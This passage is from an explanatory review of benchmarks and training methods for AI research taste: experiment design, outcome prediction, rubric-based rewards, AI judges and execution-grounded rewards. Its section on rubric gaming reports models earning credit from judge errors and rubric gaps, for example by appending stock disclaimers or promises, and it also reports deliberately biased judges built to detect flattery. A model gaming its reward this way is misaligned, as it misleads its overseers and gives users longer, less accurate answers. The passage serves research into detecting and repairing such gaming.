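The models also didn't invent new kinds of method. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the models' submissions by originality. Many combined published techniques and some changed one of them, but none qualified as "Invented", which required at least one component not found in the literature. About 1,600 further experiments from the best runs contained no inventions either. The human experts also invented nothing in these tasks. Of their submissions, 72% were combinations, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% changed a known component. The result shows that TasteVal doesn't require invention, and it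 is little evidence of whether people are better at it.

### Predicting how an experiment will turn out

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested models on this skill using 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. Each model read the task, the earlier experiments in the same run with their scores, and a description of the next experiment, then predicted its score.

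The researchers divided each error by the typical change between earlier scores in the run, so an error of 1 means the prediction missed by about as much as the score usually changes. Using the last score as the prediction gives an average error of 0.61. Identical experiments give slightly different results, so the researchers ran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that the error can't fall below about 0.21.

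The best models have closed about half of the gap between those two numbers. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year, and if that trend continued, models would close 90% of the gap in October 2030. Prediction has improved much more slowly than the compute multiplier has grown recently, so better prediction probably explains only part of the models' gains. No people took the prediction test, so it is unclear whether models do better or worse than experts at it.

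Thinking longer may help. In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to write 200,000 tokens of analysis before it could sit idle during an experiment. It often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its multiplier rose by an estimated 38%, though the interval runs from a 14% decrease to more than doubling.

### Why the same model passed one test and failed the other

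On TasteVal, Opus 4.8 was close to the best human experts. Its multiplier was 0.84, with a range that includes 1, and its final scores matched theirs. Yet both of its papers in the shadow evaluations got clear rejections. The two studies differed in many ways:

| | Shadow evaluations | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An open question | A fixed problem with a score |
| Grader | Authors who had studied the same question | A program |
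| Human standard | A paper that took months | The best expert attempt on the same budget |
| New ideas | Expected | Unnecessary |
| When work ends | When the agent decides it is finished, or at the deadline | When the budget runs out |
| Writing | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Size | Two questions | Eight tasks, six runs per model on each |

The clean metric probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. In TasteVal, a bad idea gets a bad score within hours, and the researcher can try something else. In the shadow evaluations, the agent had to decide whether a result was convincing, and it often accepted one too soon. Conclusions drawn from too little evidence appear in both studies, but TasteVal's reliable score limits the damage. An agent working on an open question can build five days of work on an early mistake.

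The experiment with hidden metrics gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. If Opus 4.8 lost the same share as the two models in that experiment, its multiplier would fall to about 0.4. It would then need two and a half times as much computing as an expert, a serious handicap, though it would still be far from useless. Those tasks were still more clearly defined than an open research question, because the models had information about the hidden score, including roughly what it rewarded.

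TasteVal also prevents one of the five failures, in which an agent declares success early and leaves most of its resources unused, because its software doesn't let a model stop before the budget runs out. The shadow evaluations may have partly measured this habit, which seems easier to fix than poor scientific judgment. But GPT-5.6 Sol used all of its credit and still produced nothing original.

Originality may matter as much as the metric. Skillfully combining known methods is enough to match the experts on TasteVal, but a NeurIPS paper has to add something new.

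The separation of researcher and coder doesn't explain the difference. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs on TasteVal, its multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as when the jobs were separate.

Researchers could learn more by giving people and agents the same open questions and six days to work on them, then having the papers graded by reviewers who don't know which ones the agents wrote. They could then give half of the agents a metric and see how much it improves their papers.

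TasteVal is good evidence against the broad claim that models can code but can't design experiments. The best models now design small experiments at least as efficiently as experts when a program scores the results. The shadow evaluations suggest that this skill isn't yet enough for projects in which an agent must decide what counts as success. That pattern fits the idea that AI does best where results are checkable, but neither study shows that training on checkable tasks caused the pattern. Jaffe and Sherburn think that labs may not yet be training directly for experimental judgment.

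### Choosing which experiments to run

TasteVal gives the model a problem, so it can't measure skill at choosing one. Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how fast AI could advance by automating its own research, and assumed that every part of research taste, including choosing problems, improves at the same rate. This moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and progress would be slower if skill at choosing problems improved more slowly than the rest.

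Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, examined a first step toward choosing problems. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, once as a single agent and once as a team. For each paper, the agent or team proposed five small experiments, set a threshold for each result in advance, estimated the chance of passing it, and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were. A separate agent attempted all 415 experiments, whatever their rank, and 412 produced a result, so Kanke could compare the choices with the results.

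AI judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. About three in five of the experiments the strongest models proposed were good, but most of their ideas were checks or natural extensions of the paper.

The agents were worse at recognizing their best ideas. Their first choice matched the judges' favorite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well, so the match rate may not reflect skill at ranking. Agents tended to write the obvious experiments first and then ranked their experiments in roughly the order they had written them. The judges also favored obvious experiments, so some of the agreement may reflect a shared preference for safe ideas.

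Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would give 0.25. The agents scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 from using the average pass rate on the other papers as the forecast. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the original paper and the five proposals, did about equally well. The agents' own reading and literature searches did not measurably improve their forecasts.

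An experiment can also be useful without passing its threshold. Four proposals tested the same idea about errors in text generation, and the judges thought all four results supported it. Three required a difference of five percentage points and passed, while the fourth required eight and failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol often set strict tests and passed only 25% of them, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 52%. The two OpenAI models also proposed about two thirds of the non-obvious experiments that went beyond the paper. A training reward for passing would therefore favor cautious predictions over interesting ones.

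These results include no human comparison, because AI models made every judgment. The agents also knew that all five experiments would run, so they had little reason to think hard about the ranking. Kanke suggests giving agents and people a limited budget to divide among their own ideas, which would directly test how they choose between them.

### Choosing directions and approaches

Experts often disagree about research proposals, so human opinion is an uncertain standard for judging them. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, using methods designed to find pairs that experts agree about. Even so, Anthropic estimates that experienced researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time. Kanke describes the models' agreement with the experts on TASTE as little better than chance.

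*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead used the published record as its main standard. The researchers gave six models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four research areas, including code generation and automated research. The models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers people published between January and August 2026. They also measured how closely the human papers in each area resembled one another and called this the human level.

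The proposals reached about 26% of the human level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. As more were written, the match leveled off far below the human level, even when there were as many proposals as human papers.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that models find promising directions more easily than concrete ways to pursue them. In automated research, groups of agents with assigned topics covered most of the tasks and methods in the human papers but combined them differently. For example, models that use only some of their parts, called experts, for each token often lose time fetching the right experts from slow memory. One human paper addressed this by retraining the component that selects experts so that it reused recent ones. One AI proposal left the model unchanged and tried to predict which experts it would need, while another arrived at the human approach.

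The lag in approaches is clearer for some models than others. In machine learning systems, one set of proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 6% of the human level in matching problems and under 3% in matching approaches. But Llama 4 Scout, a much older model, reached roughly a third of the human level on both.

Matching human papers was also a poor measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout's ideas matched human ones most often, yet expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings. A model can match human papers by proposing ordinary ideas, while an excellent new idea would not match any of them.

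The expert reviews are therefore better evidence about taste. Eleven reviewers rated 192 documents on a scale of 0 to 100 without knowing which came from AI. For presentation, they gave the AI proposals 58 and the human papers 63. The gap was wider for the idea's chance of success, where the AI proposals scored 50 and the human papers 71. Proposals that resembled no human paper scored worst on this measure, so most were probably not good ideas that researchers had overlooked.

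However, the reviewers guessed that 86% of the AI proposals came from AI, so the blinding may not have removed their biases. The comparison also favors people, because the human papers describe projects that researchers had finished and thought worth publishing, while nobody had tested the AI proposals. A fairer test would compare the AI proposals with ones that people wrote before knowing the results, including those that later failed.

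The six models were also weaker than the leaders. They included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but none of the four models that beat the experts on TasteVal. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the stronger of the six, scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on feasibility and expected success, and slightly lower on overall rating.

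## Rubrics and AI judges as rewards

TasteVal could measure experimental judgment because a program scored every result. An open research question has no such score, but a developer can write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for a good plan, and have a language model, called an AI judge, grade plans against it. The resulting score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

### From a checklist to a training score

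Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the standard method. Each task has its own rubric, in which criterion *j* has a weight *w*ⱼ. An AI judge reads the task and an attempt, then gives each criterion a mark *c*ⱼ of 1 if the attempt meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

*r* = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ

A rubric with a single criterion that a program checks gives the ordinary pass/fail reward of RLVR. A criterion can also describe a mistake, and an attempt then earns that criterion's weight by avoiding it.

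Suppose the task is to plan an experiment on whether a filter for low-quality web pages improves a small language model. A judge might mark three plans like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains models with and without the filter on the same computing budget | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repeats each training run with different random seeds | 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
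| Inspects a sample of the removed pages | 4 | No | No | Yes |
| States in advance which result would count against the filter | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Avoids testing on pages that helped to tune the filter | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Estimates the cost | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 20 | 15/20 = 0.75 | 9/20 = 0.45 | 15/20 = 0.75 |

The scores go into GRPO just as test results would. Their mean is 0.65 and their standard deviation is 0.141, so plans A and C each get an advantage of +0.71 and plan B gets −1.41. A pass/fail grader that required every criterion would have failed all three plans, and the model would have learned nothing from them.

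The example also shows a weakness of adding up points. Plan C never trains a model without the filter, so it can't show whether the filter helps. It still ties with plan A because it gets enough points on other criteria.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, measured the benefit of partial credit for a model that rewrites search queries. With a pass/fail reward, only 6.5% of the groups of rewrites contained different scores, which the model needs in order to learn from a group. With a reward that combined a rubric and a graded measure of the search results, 44% did. Experts had graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. Before using the rubric for training, the team checked it against expert labels set aside for that purpose.

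### Other ways to use a judge

Rubrics are one of several ways to grade work that has no answer key.

| Grader | How it produces a score | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | A network trained on many human comparisons returns one number | Picks up superficial patterns, such as a preference for length, and gives no reasons |
| Direct score | An AI judge reads the attempt and rates it from 1 to 10 | Has to decide for itself what matters |
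| Reference answer | An AI judge rates the attempt by comparing it with a good answer | May mark down a good answer that takes a different approach |
| Pairwise judge | An AI judge picks the better of two attempts | Needs many comparisons, and both attempts may be bad |
| Rubric | An AI judge marks each criterion | Misses whatever the list leaves out |

Developers can give a rubric to a judge that compares pairs of responses. Rubrics are attractive mainly because people can read them. In a survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that a single overall score gives little insight into why a model did well or badly. With a rubric, a developer can trace a low score to a particular criterion.

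### What training on rubrics has achieved

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. Stronger models wrote the rubrics, usually while looking at a reference answer. Compared with training on direct scores, the best version did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. It did 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

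A further experiment on 1,000 HealthBench conversations compared several graders:

| Grader during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct score | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Most of the improvement over direct scoring came from telling the judge what a good answer contains, through either a reference answer or a rubric. In all three rubric experiments, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, which Gunjal and colleagues found generally worked better than adding up weighted marks. Rubrics specific to each question worked better than one general list for all questions.

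The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, graded both the training attempts and the HealthBench test. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning what GPT-4o-mini accepts. This is less of a concern for the GPQA-Diamond result, because those questions have known answers.

#### Adding criteria one at a time

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the strongest recent results. The judge compares attempts in pairs, and an attempt's score on a criterion is the share of the other attempts it beats. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion carries half the weight, and the older ones share the rest. The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training, so the method doesn't need a stronger model.

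The 100-step interval came from a test in which they trained models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence. Scores on that criterion kept rising, but the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

Three professional annotators compared short stories from a 4-billion-parameter model trained with this method to stories from the original model, and preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares stories, the trained model beat the original 73.9% of the time, while a model trained on a fixed rubric beat it 57.5% of the time. The model trained with this method also kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, while the fixed-rubric model leveled off within a few hundred. On HealthBench, the method gained 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the fixed rubric.

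The two changes mattered on different tasks. For stories, pairwise comparison with a fixed rubric reached a win rate of 69.6%, while adding criteria gradually without pairwise comparison reached only 55.7%. On HealthBench, adding criteria gradually without pairwise comparison produced 13.4 of the 14.6 points. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can easily check whether an answer lists all the side effects of a drug, but needs something to compare with before it can rate a plot. Similarly, a judge can check whether an experiment plan includes repeated runs, but may need other plans to compare with before it can rate whether the experiment is worth running.

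Pairwise judging requires many verdicts. Eight attempts make 28 pairs, so judging them on 13 criteria takes 364 verdicts for a single task. Motwani and colleagues leave research planning to future work. They propose starting with the early stages of a project, such as collecting sources, then adding later stages and their criteria.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) avoids handwritten criteria by training a model to write rubrics that separate expert writing from the writing model's current output, then training the writing model on those rubrics. The method improved sections of academic papers, along with stories and Wikipedia articles. The learned rubrics may still be biased toward the model that helped produce them, and a well-written paper can report a badly designed experiment.

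### How models game a rubric

A model can exploit errors by the judge or gaps in the rubric that even a perfect judge would miss. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

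#### Errors by the judge

With the weak judge, training scores kept rising after the panel's scores had leveled off. The researchers regularly checked which criteria the judge had newly begun to credit. In medicine, the share of this new credit that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. In science, it rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

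Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 of these errors into three groups of similar size. In terms of the filter experiment, the errors would look like this:

- The judge accepts part of a requirement. A plan compares models with and without the filter but gives them different computing budgets.
- The judge fills in something the plan never says. A promise of "robust results" earns the points for repeated runs.
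- The judge accepts something on the right topic. A plan that discusses data quality earns the points for inspecting the removed pages.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. A better judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of errors less often.

In the later study, a model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. *Rubrics as Rewards* used the same judge, which makes that paper's HealthBench gains less certain.

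#### Gaps in the rubric

The stronger judge didn't prevent the other problem. When the panel of three models compared medical answers using the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

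The likely reason is that listing what an answer should include is easier than listing everything that could be wrong with it. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. After training, answers met 42.5% of these criteria, up from 27.6%, but met a slightly smaller share of the criteria about errors and unwanted content. They also grew longer and contained more false claims. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a criterion that rewards advice to consult a doctor, which a model can meet by adding the same sentence to every answer. Similarly, a model could end every research plan with a stock promise to repeat every run and test every component.

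Mahmoud and colleagues trained each setup only once, and they haven't shown that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline. Their evidence about quality also comes from AI judges. But the rubric-free verdicts are hard to dismiss, because the same models gave the opposite verdict when they had the rubric.

### Repairs

Using the strong judge instead of the weak one reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, but no trained model beat its original version in the rubric-free comparison.

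Developers can also stop training earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues have the model write answers while it can see the rubric, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer as the model learns the rubric. In all four main runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. With the weak judge, the training score couldn't show when to stop because it kept rising to the end.

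Another fix is to change how scores on individual criteria are combined. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups related medical criteria and gives credit only when an answer meets all the criteria in a group. Regrouping the criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the quality that ordinary rubric training had lost. Shortening the answers recovered almost none, so length wasn't the main problem there.

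Yu and colleagues go further and give an answer zero if it clearly fails any essential criterion. Under this rule, plan C in the filter example would score 0 instead of 0.75. Their system also uses a program to check every criterion it can. A language model extracts a value from the answer without seeing the correct value, and the program compares the two. In a research plan, a program could check the number of repeated runs or the total budget this way. On 15 benchmarks of questions about images, the method beat ordinary RLVR by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data.

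A rubric that changes during training is harder to game. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes randomly chosen criteria at each step, so the model can't rely on a template that fits the full list. When Motwani and colleagues tried this as an alternative to their own method, it raised the win rate on FictionBench from 57.5% to 65.7% but lowered it on another writing benchmark from 61.1% to 55.4%.

*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training, so developers can combine it with the other methods. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately gives judges known biases, which lets researchers study how training exploits them and test ways to detect flattery or self-praise.

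These results come from different tasks and models, so they don't show which repair works best. Most of the repairs make the judge apply the existing criteria more strictly, but none guarantees that those criteria cover the flaw that matters.

### Rubrics from research papers

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) applied the method to research plans. A published paper describes a problem and a solution that experts accepted, so the team, mostly at Meta, created training tasks by having a language model write a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan from each paper. The machine learning set had 6,872 goals from papers at two leading conferences.

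The team used GRPO to train a model with 30 billion parameters, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. Only the judge could see the criteria and a reference solution. For each criterion, the judge looked at the relevant part of the plan and listed any violations of seven general guidelines, such as vagueness or unnecessary cost. The criterion counted as met only if there were none. Early plans grew very long, so the team limited them to 750 words.

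Twenty-five machine learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals, with three experts on each.

| Question | Share preferring the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Better overall | 70.0% |
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Sounder investigation | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible | 36.4% |

This is good evidence that rubric training can improve research plans in ways experts notice, though the improvement was modest, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The two weak results resemble the gaming in medicine, because the plans became more thorough but less practical. The judge assessed cost poorly, and its efficiency scores rose while a stronger model's fell. After about 120 steps, its overall scores also diverged from the stronger model's, so the team used the version from step 100.

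All three experts agreed on only 33 goals, and they chose the trained model's plan on 31 of those. Experts who each had a 70% chance of choosing the trained model's plan, whatever the goal, would agree unanimously about as often. The study is therefore stronger evidence of a general improvement than of which plans are good.

Training a smaller model to copy the reference solutions lowered the share of criteria it met from 12.0% to 3.4%, while rubric training raised it to as much as 29.7%. A model trained on medical goals also did 15% better on machine learning goals, according to AI judges, so some of the skill carried over between fields. Nobody ran any of the planned experiments, so the 73.4% for better results is a forecast by experts.

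#### Criteria that repeat the question

One of the published tasks asks for a "fully automated" way to improve the documentation of software tools, and its first criterion is that the method must be fully automated. Checking this has some value because models do overlook requirements, but a plan can earn the point by repeating the question.

In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that a reader could infer between 11.9% and 34.1% of the rubric criteria in earlier datasets from the question alone. They cut this to 3.7% by writing each question from a paper's goal and background, and basing the criteria on a reference answer written from its methods and experiments. They also used each rubric twice in training. First, a copy of the model that could see the rubric gave the copy being trained feedback on each token, which is much more detailed than one score per plan. Then they trained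 the model on the rubric score with GRPO as usual.

Average scores on five benchmarks rose by about 5 points for each of three small models. AI judges produced all of these scores, so the study has no expert comparison like Goel's. Separating the question from the criteria also makes the criteria depend even more on what the paper's authors did, so a better plan could lose points for taking a different approach.

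### How well AI judges agree with experts

Training a model on an AI judge's opinion of research makes sense only if the judge can tell good research from bad. Studies that compare AI judges with experts on research proposals seem to reach conflicting conclusions about whether AI judges can do this.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found the weakest agreement, on the Anthropic benchmark mentioned earlier. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed on 53% of comparisons, barely above chance. The benchmark keeps only pairs where a researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with 77% of these choices. The best AI judge, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and most other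 models were close to chance.

Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave a proposal too much credit for closely answering the question that inspired the proposal, despite being instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 affected pairs. Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy on pairs that answered different questions. Because some of the models' difficulty came from specific problems like these, better instructions or training might close some of the gap.

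*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 votes from 105 computer scientists on AI-written research ideas. The best AI judge agreed with the scientists on overall quality 72.6% of the time, and most judges scored below 70%. The judges were least accurate on feasibility, which also suffered when Goel and colleagues trained on an AI judge. In two smaller studies, AI judges did about as well as individual experts. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) compared verdicts on finished AI-written reports, and *IdeaScientist* (2026) compared scores for proposals.

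| Study | Material | AI judge and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | 92 selected pairs of proposals | 60% (best judge) | 77% |
| Ideation Arena | Pairs of research ideas | 72.6% (best judge) | 56.8%, with ties as half votes |
| The Alien Space of Science | 10 pairs of reports | 68% | 58% |
| IdeaScientist | 50 proposals | Correlation of 0.51 to 0.59 (top three judges) | Correlation of 0.56 |

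The main difference is in the last column. TASTE selected pairs on which experts tend to agree, and the other studies mostly didn't. Matching the average expert is much easier when experts often disagree.

In a simple model, one item in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability *a*. Two experts then agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². If they agree 58% of the time, *a* is 0.70, and even a perfect judge would match an individual expert only 70% of the time. The judge that matched experts 68% of the time would then be right about 95% of the time. By the same calculation, Fable 5 would be right about 64% of the time on TASTE.

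The 95% is very uncertain, because ten pairs are also consistent with a judge that is right only 60% of the time. The calculation also assumes that experts and AI judges make mistakes independently. If both favor polished writing, they can agree and both be wrong. In a larger sample, Goel and colleagues found that a jury of three leading models agreed with experts only modestly, with a kappa of 0.30 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

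### Is good research easier to recognize than to produce?

The case for training researchers with AI judges rests on the idea that a model can recognize better work than it usually produces. Motwani and colleagues call this the generation-verification gap and give it a testable definition. A model has the gap if the attempt it selects from *N* of its own is better, on average, than a single attempt. A model with this gap can pick out its best attempts, learn to produce work like them, and repeat the process.

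The gap exists for short stories. GPT-5.2 preferred the stories that a model had selected from its own attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts and the size of the model. Researchers could run the same test on experiment plans before training anything. A model would write 16 plans and choose one, and experts would compare its choice with a plan picked at random.

Judging research is probably somewhat easier than doing it, since a reader can notice a missing control without being able to invent the experiment. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers raised many of the experts' objections to papers that the same model had written. A judge can also have information that the planner lacks. Goel and colleagues, for example, gave their judge criteria from the published paper. That advantage disappears on new problems, which have no published paper to take criteria from.

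Other evidence suggests the gap is small where it matters most. In Kanke's experiments, agents were poor at picking their own best ideas. Noticing a flaw is also easier than recognizing an important result, and a judge that only finds flaws will favor safe, complete and ordinary plans.

#### What accuracy a judge would need

A judge can have high accuracy and still be useless for training. If 5% of plans are good, a judge that rejects every plan is right 95% of the time but gives the model nothing to learn from. Wrongly accepted plans matter too. When good plans are rare, even a low rate of wrong acceptances lets through many bad ones, as with tests for code.

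A judge that accepts 80% of good plans could accept only about one in 200 bad ones if bad plans are to make up less than a tenth of what it rewards. To show this with 95% confidence, the judge would have to be tested on more than 600 bad plans without accepting any. The test would also need many good plans, to check that the judge doesn't meet this standard by rejecting nearly everything.

A reward can be less accurate if it is only used to rank attempts. GRPO only needs better plans to score higher on average, so a judge that picks the better of two plans 60% of the time still moves the model toward better plans, and random errors average out over thousands of comparisons. This is probably why Goel and colleagues could improve plans with an imperfect judge. But a consistent error, such as a preference for complicated plans, doesn't average out, and training makes it worse.

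The judge's task also gets harder as the model improves. At first, the judge has to separate vague plans from competent ones. Later, all eight plans in a group may be competent, and the judge has to tell which is excellent. TASTE doesn't measure this harder task, because it keeps only pairs that a researcher scored far apart. Even on those pairs, the best model reached only 60%.

A convincing test of the judge would therefore include strong plans as well as weak ones, and unusual plans that turned out well. Researchers would measure separately how often the judge accepts good plans, accepts bad ones, and ranks two good plans correctly. They would then repeat the test on plans from a model trained against the judge, since those are the most likely to benefit from its errors. Experts disagree too often to label all these plans reliably, so someone would have to run the experiments for many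 of them.

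## Rewards from experiments that are run

A developer can let the model propose an experiment or choose a next step, run the experiment, and use the result as the reward, instead of relying on an AI judge's guess about whether a research plan will work. A program then does the grading, as in ordinary RLVR, but each grade requires running a real experiment.

### Ideas before and after execution

People are also bad at judging untested ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas about language processing. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Each researcher picked preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether a human or the AI had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments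 and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method.

Fifty-eight expert reviewers then scored the finished projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from. Reviewers in an earlier study had scored written proposals for the same ideas.

| Average score (1 to 10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
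|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before execution and lower on all four afterward. Their scores also fell significantly more on each measure. It is less certain that the human ideas were better, because the difference after execution isn't statistically significant when each project counts once.

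Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method worked, whereas reviewers of the proposals had often assumed it would. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements that the earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. The proposals for six AI ideas called for human raters, but the researchers used cheaper automatic evaluations instead. Leaving out those six ideas didn't change the conclusions.

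In most comparisons, an idea's score as a proposal was only weakly related to its score after execution. A grader trained to imitate the reviewers who scored the proposals would have favored the AI ideas, which did no better when executed. The study covered only new ways of prompting language models, and its AI agent used a model that is now very old, so the gap may be different today.

### Training a model on experimental results

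Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, automated the whole process. One language model describes an idea in words, another model or a copy of the same one writes the code, and a cluster of GPUs runs it and returns a score. The team used two research problems:

- **Pre-training:** improve code from the NanoGPT speedrun so that a model with 124 million parameters reaches the lowest possible validation loss in 25 minutes.
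- **Post-training:** improve an implementation of GRPO so that a model with 1.5 billion parameters solves as many mathematics problems as possible after a fixed training time.

The researchers began with an evolutionary search, which doesn't change the parameters of the model that proposes ideas. In each round, the model received earlier ideas with their results, combined those that had beaten the starting code, and proposed some new ideas that differed from all earlier ones. The search ran for ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas.

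| | Post-training: accuracy | Pre-training: time to reach the speedrun's target loss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best result of the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The search narrowly beat the best student on the post-training task, which a Stanford graduate course had also set. Its winning recipe removed clipping from GRPO and then tuned the settings. The search nearly halved the training time on the pre-training task, but its best run still took about nine times as long as the human record. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 leveled off early.

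The researchers then used the same results as rewards for reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, with GRPO and gave a score of zero to any idea whose code failed. On post-training, the average score rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds. On pre-training, where the reward was 1 divided by the loss, the average rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. The score of the best idea in each round did not clearly improve on either problem.

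The ideas also became much less varied. In the first pre-training round, 51 of 128 ideas proposed one of two simple changes, either swapping one method of normalizing the model's internal signals for another or averaging saved copies of the model. By the last round, 119 did. The reasoning of the model generating the ideas also became shorter, probably because ideas that followed long reasoning were more likely to fail when run.

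The reward itself encouraged this caution. Unchanged pre-training code earns 1/3.255 = 0.307, which is more than the trained model's average. The best recipe from the search had a loss of 3.141 and would earn 0.318, so an idea that good would have to run successfully more than 96% of the time to earn as much, on average, as changing nothing. The model therefore earns more on average from a trivial change that always runs than from an excellent one that fails one time in ten. A laboratory would prefer the excellent one, because it can keep the best of 128 ideas and discard the rest.

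Si and colleagues tried showing the model earlier ideas, rewarding longer responses, and penalizing ideas that repeated the wording of previous ones. None brought a clear gain in the early rounds, so they stopped the experiments. They didn't try a reward that measures improvement over the starting code and penalizes failures only mildly, which would make ambitious ideas less risky.

The search used much stronger models than the reinforcement learning did, so the study doesn't show that search is the better method. Each reinforcement learning run also trained on a single research problem, which made memorizing a stock answer a good strategy. Memorizing would work less well for a model that had to handle hundreds of different problems.

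### Choosing between two next steps

A single score for a long project gives little information about which decisions helped, which is the problem of credit assignment again. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolate individual decisions by searching records of agents' past work for forks, points where an agent could go in either of two directions and one turned out better. They call the ability to choose the better direction "taste", although it is narrower than research taste because someone else has already set the task.

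The records contain 2,677 attempts at software engineering tasks and 1,132 attempts at AI research tasks. Forks come from them in two ways:

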